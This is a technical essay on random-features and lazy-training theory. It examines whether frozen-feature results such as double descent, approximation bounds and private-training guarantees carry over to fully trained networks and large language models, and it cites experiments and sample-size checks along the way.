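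1. Add up about 6d² ReLU neurons with the same weight vector w, different biases and alternating signs. The sum is a triangle wave in wᵀx that moves between −1 and 1 with period 4. If w has length d = 100, one standard deviation of wᵀx covers 25 periods.
2. Such waves are almost uncorrelated when they run in different directions. Any function chosen in advance therefore has an exponentially small correlation with a wave in a random direction.
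3. A weighted sum of p features then has a correlation with the wave of at most p · max|θᵢ| · e^(−cd). Unless this is sizeable, the squared error stays close to the wave's own power, which is at least 1/6.
4. If the features could approximate every neuron in the wave accurately, they could approximate the wave. At least one of the neurons must therefore be hard. The inputs and the first-layer weights favour no direction, so the same holds for every direction of w.

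The wave contains so many neurons that each one must be approximated very accurately. Multiplying the target by d² raises the permitted error to 1/50 and increases the length of the weight vector from d to d³.

Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, showed that the number of features must be exponential even without the condition on the weights. Since p features span at most p dimensions, they can capture at most a fraction p/N, on average, of each of N uncorrelated functions of equal power, and here N is exponential in d. This argument applies to squared loss. The case against frozen features is much weaker for classification error, where they showed that proving a comparable bound would settle a long-standing question about the size of circuits.

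### How far the exponential bound reaches

The bound depends on requiring very high accuracy. At d = 100, w*ᵀx has a standard deviation of one million. A neuron with this weight and no bias has a mean squared output of 5 × 10¹¹, so an error of 1/50 is about one part in 25 trillion of that output.

A neuron with a weight vector of length one and no bias is much easier to learn. Its constant, linear and quadratic parts make up about 98% of its power, and frozen ReLU features can represent all three once p is well above d². The remaining squared error is about 0.011, which meets the theorem's target of 1/50.

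Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021) worked out how the required width depends on accuracy in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*. For functions on a cube with slope at most L and a root-mean-square error of ε, the width needed in the worst case is exponential in the smaller of L²/ε² and d, up to logarithms. If L and ε are fixed, the width grows only like a power of d. But the power is of order 1/ε², so with L = 1 and ε = 0.1 it is of order 100, which is also unattainable in practice. The model can still approximate any continuous function with enough features, as the survey *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020) points out, so the objection is about how many features it needs.

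### The cost in samples at d = 100

A model with frozen features needs extra samples even to reach ordinary accuracy. One example is the target erf(uᵀx), which depends on a single direction u, with Gaussian inputs and no label noise. Its power is 0.465, of which the linear part contributes 0.424, the cubic part 0.031 and the higher parts 0.009.

A model with frozen features does not benefit when the target depends on only one direction of the input. As on the polynomial staircase, it has to learn all 171,600 cubic functions to learn one. Learning 90% of the target's cubic part takes at least 154,000 samples with any activation.

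A method that adapts can first estimate u, for example with the simple estimate β̂ = Xᵀy/n, the average of the inputs weighted by their labels. It can then fit a curve in the single variable β̂ᵀx, which needs only a small additional sample. The table compares the resulting error with that of a very wide frozen model. The frozen model's error is calculated from the general formula of Defilippis and colleagues, with the most favourable activation and ridge penalty.

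| Samples | Cosine between β̂ and u | Error with learned direction | Error with frozen features, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.006 | 0.039 |
| 100,000 | 0.9995 | 0.0006 | 0.028 |

With 1,000 samples, the frozen model does slightly better than the model that uses an estimate of u, because that estimate is still rough. With 10,000, the frozen model does much worse. It would need over 20 million samples to reach an error of 0.006, because it would also have to learn part of the fifth-degree functions.

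### When a real network behaves like a frozen one

Some real networks have the same limitation, because their parameters barely move during training. Let θ now stand for all the parameters of a network and θ₀ for their starting values. As long as θ stays close to θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is the NTK model mentioned earlier. It is linear in θ. Its features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter at the random starting point, and they stay fixed during training. Theorists call this the linearised or "lazy" regime.

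*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) attributes the regime to the scale of the output more than to the number of parameters. For example, suppose a model with one parameter w and output α(w² − 1) starts at w = 1 and is trained to output 1. With α = 1, w must move to 1.41, which increases the derivative of the output by 41%. With α = 100, w only has to move to 1.005 and the derivative changes by 0.5%, so the linear approximation is almost exact.

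Width has a similar effect under some initialisations. Suppose p hidden neurons have output weights of size a, and each neuron's activation shifts by δ in the useful direction. The output then changes by about p·a·δ. With a = 1/√p, the standard choice in NTK theory, each neuron has to shift by only about 1/√p to change the output by 1. For 10,000 neurons, that shift is 0.01. With a = 1/p, the mean-field scaling, each neuron has to shift by about 1, so the features change substantially. An extremely wide network can therefore still learn features. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* stresses this point and adds that infinite-width limits outside the lazy regime can outperform those inside it.

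According to *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint* (2024), almost any network can train lazily if its initial output scale grows at least as fast as some positive power of the width. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) found that, for some initialisations, lazy training requires scaling up the output by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of layers. The experiments in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* suggest that lazy training is undesirable in practice for convolutional networks.

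Many early guarantees for wide networks rely on this regime. They show that gradient descent succeeds while the inner layers stay near their starting values, so they cover only tasks that random features can already solve. Yehudai and Shamir illustrate this with their own theorem that a wide two-layer network learns polynomials of bounded degree. The theorem requires a width polynomial in the input dimension d, but for linear functions at d = 100 this width exceeds 10³⁸ neurons, even with all other constants set to one.

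### One large gradient step

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, calculate the effect of taking one gradient step on the first layer of a two-layer network with mean-field scaling. After this step, they freeze the first layer and fit the second by ridge regression on new data. The sizes d, n and p grow in proportion.

At the start, the network's output is close to zero, so the error on each sample is about the size of its label. The gradient for neuron i is then approximately a multiple of its output weight aᵢ times β̂, the label-weighted average of the inputs from the example above. Every neuron moves along the same line, and the first layer becomes

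V + ημ₁aβ̂ᵀ,

where η is the step size and a is the vector of output weights, in suitable units. The added matrix has rank one and appears as a "spike", a single large singular value that stands apart from those of the random matrix. Its direction β̂ aligns with the linear part of the target. In simulations, the kernel matrix of the new features also had an isolated eigenvector that correlated with the training labels.

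With a step size that stays constant as the network grows, the spike can stand out, but no single neuron changes much. The test error falls, but Ba and colleagues proved that Gaussian equivalence still holds for odd activations, so the model still learns only the linear part of the target. The improvement vanishes when the network is much wider than d.

With a step size of order √p, each neuron's weight vector changes by an amount comparable to its own length. For a target that depends on uᵀx, neuron i then computes roughly

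φ(vᵢᵀx + cᵢuᵀx),

where cᵢ varies from neuron to neuron. The second layer can combine neurons with different cᵢ into a curve in uᵀx. For the erf target and erf activation this works exactly, because averaging erf(√3·z + ξ) over a standard Gaussian ξ gives erf(z). The random part vᵢᵀx takes the place of ξ, so the neurons with cᵢ near √3 jointly reproduce the target.

In this case the error is at most of order d/n. In the same regime, ridge regression on the initial random features, on the NTK features or with any of a broad class of rotation-invariant kernels has an error of at least 0.040, the power of the target's nonlinear part. When both activation and target are tanh, Ba and colleagues proved only that one step beats the corresponding limit. Their general bound is useful only if the shifted neurons can closely approximate the target, and they expect most other pairs of activation and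 target to need more than one step. Using fresh data for the second layer also makes the analysis easier than in ordinary training, where both layers are trained on the same samples.

### More steps and more layers

A single gradient step finds only one direction, and only if the target has a linear part. If the target is the cubic Hermite polynomial He₃(uᵀx), β̂ contains no information about u when n is proportional to d. According to the summary of earlier work in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026), learning this target with one step takes on the order of d³ samples, the same power of d as with frozen features.

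Moniri and Hassani analysed a second step. Let ŷ = β̂ᵀx be the linear prediction that the first step has built into the network. The second gradient contains the directions

Xᵀ(y·ŷᵏ)/n for k = 0, 1, 2, …,

where the products apply sample by sample. If the step sizes are p^α₁ and p^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2, the number of new directions strong enough to matter is at most α₂/(1/2 − α₁), rounded down. For small steps this is zero, and two steps on the same data amount to a single step of their combined size.

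If the second step uses fresh samples, the network still learns nothing about He₃(uᵀx) from the new directions. If it reuses the same samples, the network can find the general feature u because it has retained information about individual labels. Each training sample contributed to β̂, so its own prediction ŷᵢ contains a term (d/n)yᵢ. For k = 2, the product y·ŷ² therefore includes a multiple of y³, which has a linear part in uᵀx although y has none.

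A simulation with d = 14,000, n = 40,000 and p = 20,000 confirmed this. The second-largest singular vector of the first layer aligned with u when the researchers reused the data, but not when they used fresh data. For an even target such as (uᵀx)² − 1, however, the formula gives no alignment with either reused or fresh data, because u and −u explain the labels equally well.

*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) extends the one-step analysis to networks with many layers but no activation function. One gradient step gives every layer a low-rank spike aligned with the target. This lowers the test error when the inputs vary strongly along directions that matter for the target. The analysis gives closed formulas, but it only covers networks that represent linear functions of their input.

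Depth also helps with nonlinear targets that have a hierarchical structure. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) describes such targets and shows that deeper networks trained by gradient descent have an advantage on them over shallow networks and random features. This fills a gap that *Deep learning* acknowledged in 2021, when none of the results it reviewed gave a reason to prefer deeper networks.

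### Private training with a trained first layer

Feature learning also adds new ways for private training to fail. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) analyses noisy gradient descent in a two-layer convolutional network. Each input contains a signal that carries the class, and data noise that is separate from the noise added during training. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) summarises this line of work as showing that private training needs a stronger signal relative to the data noise than ordinary training does. If an ordinary network memorises the data noise, a private one often does too.

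*Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* also finds a case where the noise added for privacy helps. The network's activation function is nearly flat close to zero, so ordinary gradient descent can get stuck near its starting point. The added noise can push neurons onto the steeper part of the function, where they begin to learn the signal, as long as the noise is not strong enough to overwhelm that signal.

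*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) studies data in which each class has a common feature and a rare one, and finds that private training harms fairness and robustness. This does not contradict Bombari and Mondelli's theorem that extra width need not make private training less accurate. But their theorem concerns the average error on a target whose learnable part is linear, using features that are fixed before training, so it cannot show whether a network would fail to learn a feature that few people in the data share.

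### What a frozen-feature result proves

People who use the RF model have a good reply to the objection. Before most of the exact formulas existed, Belkin, Ma and Mandal trained kernel machines to fit their training labels exactly on six real and two synthetic datasets, in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (2018). The machines predicted well on new data, even when the labels were very noisy. A kernel machine is equivalent to a two-layer network with a fixed first layer, so they concluded that deep structure is unlikely to play a significant role in good prediction despite an exact fit. Wilson makes the same argument about double descent, which he shows in both a linear random features model and a ResNet.

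Because the RF model's features are fixed, any phenomenon that occurs in it does not require feature learning. The same phenomenon may still have a different cause in a network that learns its features. A ResNet's test error, for example, could peak because of a nearly singular feature matrix, as in the RF model, for another reason, or for several reasons at once.

The same reasoning applies to failures. Iurada and colleagues recovered training images from both RF models and networks with every layer trained, so training data can leak without feature learning. Feature learning may still affect how much leaks, as in the experiments of Tansley and colleagues, where changes in the first-layer weights helped the attacker.

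A frozen-feature result is most conclusive against a universal claim, because one counterexample is enough. Bombari and Mondelli's theorem refutes the claim that private training must lose accuracy as parameters are added, even if the RF model resembles no network in use. The theorem does not show that a particular trained network would lose little accuracy if trained privately. Such a network may owe much of its accuracy to learned features, and the theorem does not cover how much accuracy is lost by learning those privately.

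When only the RF model fails, we can infer little about the limits of trained networks. Yehudai and Shamir's theorem on single neurons is an example. They use it to argue that random features cannot fully explain why networks succeed, though they accept that the approach captures important aspects of training. Their bound limits which functions the model can express. It does not affect the formulas for test error, stability and reconstruction, because these describe the model's behaviour on whatever target it is given, including the part of the target it cannot learn.

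When a trained network succeeds where the RF model fails, we can safely credit feature learning only if nothing else differs between the two. A practical network usually also has more layers, a different loss and an architecture suited to its data, and Wilson points out that kernel methods can learn their features as well. Ba and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two models that have the same architecture and the same ridge regression in the second layer, and differ only by one gradient step in the first.

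## Checking whether a result carries over to a trained network

A result about random features may or may not hold for a network that trains all its layers. One can check in four steps, beginning with the cheapest:

1. Put the real n, d and p into the assumptions.
2. Simulate the RF model at a moderate size and compare the errors with the formula.
3. Replace the artificial inputs, the squared loss and full-batch gradient descent, one at a time.
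4. Train the same network with its early layers frozen and with every layer trained, and compare the two curves.

In the RF model without a ridge penalty, for example, test error falls steadily as p grows past the interpolation threshold. This follows from the formulas, where p appears only through n/(p − n). The same result may not explain why larger language models predict better.

### Put in the real sizes

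One can check whether a result carries over by setting unknown constants to one, keeping the logarithms, and testing each condition against the real sizes. A result fails this check if the sizes miss a condition by a wide margin, or if the guaranteed error is no better than that of a trivial prediction, as with the privacy theorem on CIFAR-10.

The claim holds only when the number of parameters, p, exceeds the number of training samples, n. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so n is roughly the number of training tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models, one of which has 34.8 billion parameters and was trained on 21.9 trillion tokens, or 630 tokens per parameter. The largest has 379 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 20 tokens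 per parameter. In all three models, p is far below n.

Counting equations is crude for a network with many outputs, so it helps to check storage too. The largest K2-Horizon model ended pre-training, the long first stage of next-token prediction, with a loss of about 0.98, or 1.4 bits per token. Fitting all 15.1 trillion tokens exactly would require storing some 21 trillion more bits. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer (the standard language-model architecture) to memorise random pairs, and it stored about 3 bits per parameter. At that rate, the K2-Horizon model could store about a twentieth of the bits it would need, so it cannot interpolate its training data and the claim does not apply to its pre-training.

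Results that depend on d have a further problem, because text has no obvious input dimension. For the model with 34.8 billion parameters, three reasonable choices give very different answers:

| Choice of d | Value | log n / log d |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector that represents one token | 5,120 | 3.6 |
| Number of different tokens | 250,624 | 2.5 |
| All the vectors in a context of 8,192 tokens | 42 million | 1.8 |

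According to the polynomial staircase, the model would learn cubic functions under the first choice and only linear ones under the last. The value of n is also uncertain, since neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Counting whole contexts instead of tokens reduces n to 2.7 billion. Because the theorem's prediction changes with such choices, it gives no definite result for text. The general formula of Defilippis and colleagues is safer, because it uses weights that one can estimate from data.

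### Simulate the model

One can draw V and the inputs as the theorem prescribes, fit θ, and average the error over about 20 draws. For ReLU features with d = 100, n = 300, a linear target of power 1 and noise of variance 0.5, the error should be about 0.83 at p = 600 and 0.40 at p = 1,200. One can then repeat the test with all the sizes doubled.

If the gap to the formula stays the same as the sizes double, an assumption such as Gaussian equivalence is wrong. If the gap shrinks but is still large at the size of interest, the theorem is correct but describes much larger problems. Rounding can also produce a gap. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) found that single-precision arithmetic makes some kernel calculations inaccurate with about 10,000 samples or more. The risk is greatest near p = n, where the feature matrix is almost singular.

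The claim passes this step easily, since Mei and Montanari's simulations matched the formula at d = 100.

### Change one ingredient at a time

The first test replaces the artificial inputs with real ones and changes nothing else. If the curve changes shape, the result depended on the artificial data. If only the peak moves, as it does with rare features in Sous and Winer's linear model, one can find the new threshold by checking where the training error reaches zero.

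The next step is to replace the squared loss with cross-entropy, which language models use. It equals −log q, where q is the probability the model gave the correct answer. Like the logistic loss, it never reaches zero at finite weights, so interpolation can only mean a training loss close to zero. The threshold also shifts, because with two classes and random labels, a linear classifier can separate the training samples once p exceeds about n/2, while fitting n arbitrary numbers takes p = n.

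The peak and second descent still appear under cross-entropy, so the claim does not fail here. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) reports the usual peak in test cross-entropy for convolutional networks of varying width, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. An average over several models, sampled with a noisy form of gradient descent, had no such peak. Averaging has much the same effect in the RF model. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, image networks performed slightly but consistently better with cross-entropy than with squared loss.

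The next step is to switch to minibatches. In the RF model with squared loss, a run that starts from zero and reaches an exact fit should still end at θ*, so if the errors differ, the run has probably not converged. AdamW, which was used to train K2-Horizon, however, rescales each coordinate separately and can therefore end at a different exact fit.

For networks with trained layers, the learning rate and weight decay (a ridge penalty on all the weights) matter more than the batches. Lee and colleagues found that a large learning rate or weight decay can make networks behave differently from kernels, even at large widths.

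Training with a single pass over the data removes the threshold. The loss on each sample is computed before the model has trained on it, so the training loss already measures the error on new data. Real training often repeats some of the data but not all of it. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that GPT-3's training made less than one pass over its web text but 3.4 passes over Wikipedia.

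### Freeze the early layers, then train them

One way to check is to train the same architecture twice, once with everything except the last layer frozen at its random starting values and once with all layers free. Repeating this over a wide range of widths or sample sizes gives two error curves to plot on logarithmic axes. The result does not carry over if the slopes clearly differ, or if one curve has a peak or an upturn that the other lacks.

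The level of the error is a poor guide to whether a result carries over to a trained network. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) point out in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that which of two models does better can change with the size of the dataset and the training settings. The ranking also depended on the architecture in Lee and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, where kernels that correspond to infinitely wide networks beat fully connected networks but lost to convolutional networks that average their features over the image. The kernel with only the last layer trained, which is the closest to random features, usually did better than the NTK.

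Slopes gave a clearer answer. Vyas and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses and compared it with its linearised versions, whose features are fixed:

| Model | Error falls like | Ten times the data divides the error by |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | n^(−0.307) | 2.0 |
| Linearised, infinite width | n^(−0.213) | 1.6 |
| Linearised, same width | n^(−0.185) | 1.5 |

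The network kept its advantage when the learning rate, width or batch size changed. Therefore, at least for images, a fixed-feature result about how fast error falls with data does not carry over to a trained network.

The evidence for the claim about width is mixed. Most networks in Lee and colleagues' experiments improved steadily as they became wider, but one type of convolutional network did best at an intermediate width, even though all the widths were overparameterised. In Vyas and colleagues' experiment with 4,000 training images, the network also improved with width at first, then got worse and approached the error of the infinitely wide kernel. In both cases, the error rose under the NTK scaling, where each neuron's features change less as the network widens. An RF model cannot show this rise because it has no feature learning that could weaken with width.

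In other comparisons, the shape of the curve carries over to the trained network. Urfin and colleagues found that the peak occurs where the training loss vanishes, both in their RF formulas and in a trained U-Net. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) trained small transformers with squared loss on 40,000 particle jets. The error peaked and then fell, but never below that of the best small model. This is compatible with the claim, which does not require the second descent to go lower than the first.

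For transformers, the available tests mostly compare levels at a fixed size. Dong and colleagues froze parts of a language model at random values. Attention is how a transformer combines information from different positions, and its query and key weights determine which positions matter.

| Model | Log-perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | Retrieving a value from a list |
|---|---|---|
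| All weights trained | 2.78 | 100% |
| Query and key weights frozen | 3.07 | 97% |
| Attention pattern random and fixed | 3.73 | 11% |

*Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) likewise found that freezing attention made little difference on every task but one, while freezing the other intermediate layers as well usually hurt performance. In these experiments, many of the layers that build features are still trained. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) comes closer to the RF model by training only the first and last layers. Testing the claim on text would require training such models at many widths on a dataset small enough for them to fit exactly.

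### Language models on repeated data

A language model passes the threshold when it is trained on a small enough dataset repeated often enough. Jha and colleagues fixed the total number of training tokens at 20 per parameter and reduced the number of distinct tokens. The training loss fell below 0.01 with 512 passes over the data for a model with 80 million parameters, and with 160 passes for one with 200 million. These runs had about 26 and 8 parameters per distinct token, so the threshold is well above p = n for this amount of training. As the distinct data shrank, the validation loss rose to a peak and then fell. The RF model has a similar peak when p is fixed and n varies, although in these experiments the number of passes changed too.

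They also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The damage from repetition varied with the total number of parameters rather than the number used for each token, which supports counting all trained parameters in p.

The most direct test of the claim is by Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained models of four sizes on the same 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the largest model did worse than the second largest, even with the number of passes tuned. When they tuned weight decay for each size as well, the loss fell steadily:

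| Parameters | Parameters per token | Best weight decay | Loss on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.75 | 0.8 | 3.78 |
| 300 million | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.60 |
| 600 million | 3 | 3.2 | 3.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 3.2 | 3.47 |

The curve is 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters. The part that depends on size falls almost exactly like 1/N, as the corresponding part of the RF error does for large p. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the curve has three constants and was fitted to only four points.

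Averaging several models has different effects in the RF model and in trained networks. In the RF model, averaging many exact fits with independent first layers gives approximately the prediction of one infinitely wide model, so an ensemble cannot do better than infinite width with a well-chosen ridge. Kim and colleagues found that averaging three models with 300 million parameters each beat the limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size. They suggest that separately trained models learn different features, which RF models cannot do because their features are frozen.

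Without this tuning, larger models can get worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted the harm from repetition with a term

P · R · N/U,

where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. The term is zero for a single pass and grows with model size. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. They used at most 16 passes, so many of their models were probably still on the rising side of the peak. According to *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), larger models should make fewer passes when the amount of distinct data is fixed, which amounts to stopping earlier.

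Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, and suggest regularisation and early stopping as possible reasons. A simpler reason may be that a model trained on 20 or more fresh tokens per parameter never gets near the interpolation threshold.

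### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller dataset for a particular task, passes the size check more easily. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) trained about 628,000 parameters in one set-up, and one of their datasets has 50,000 film reviews. The features come from the pre-trained model instead of being random, but they stay nearly fixed if fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites evidence that language models are often close to this regime.

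Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured how close a fine-tuned model's predictions are to those of its linearised version. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, with cross-entropy and AdamW, and added a penalty λ on the distance from the pre-trained weights. The divergence in the table compares these two sets of predictions, and zero means they are identical.

| Penalty λ | Grammar task: divergence | Grammar task: accuracy | Sentiment task: divergence | Sentiment task: accuracy |
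|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 79.7% | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 79.6% | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.11 | 74.6% | 0.32 | 89.3% |

A moderate penalty made the model closer to linear with almost no loss of accuracy, but on the sentiment task the two sets of predictions still differed considerably. Anyone who applies a fixed-feature result to fine-tuning should therefore measure this difference first. Even when it is small, the formulas must use the eigenvalues of the pre-trained features instead of the Hermite coefficients.

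Random features results carry over even less directly to reinforcement learning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines the objective as the average reward r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y that the model generates. The answers change as the parameters change, so there is no fixed vector of labels Y to fit and no threshold at p = n. The objective is not quadratic in θ even if the features are frozen. Statisticians have only begun to study this setting, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as an open question when right-or-wrong rewards are enough for learning. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained this way in five domains. The developers then merged the five resulting models and fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations.

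### What the claim predicts for a current model

The claim does not apply to ordinary pre-training. Models there are below the threshold, and larger ones predict better because their extra parameters capture more of the pattern in the text.

It does predict what should happen with heavy training on a small specialised dataset. Suppose a developer trains models of several sizes, up to 379 billion parameters, with many passes over 50 billion tokens. The largest has about 7.6 parameters per token, close to the highest ratio that Kim and colleagues tested. If weight decay is tuned for each size, the loss should keep falling as the models grow, and the gap between the loss and its limit should roughly halve each time model size doubles. With the usual weight decay, a larger model may well do worse.

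The RF model cannot provide the limit itself, and its exponents are equally unreliable for ordinary pre-training. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that exponents from random features differ from those of real language models, whose loss falls with size at an exponent of only about 0.05 to 0.1. A lower loss after pre-training also does not determine how the model will perform after reinforcement learning.
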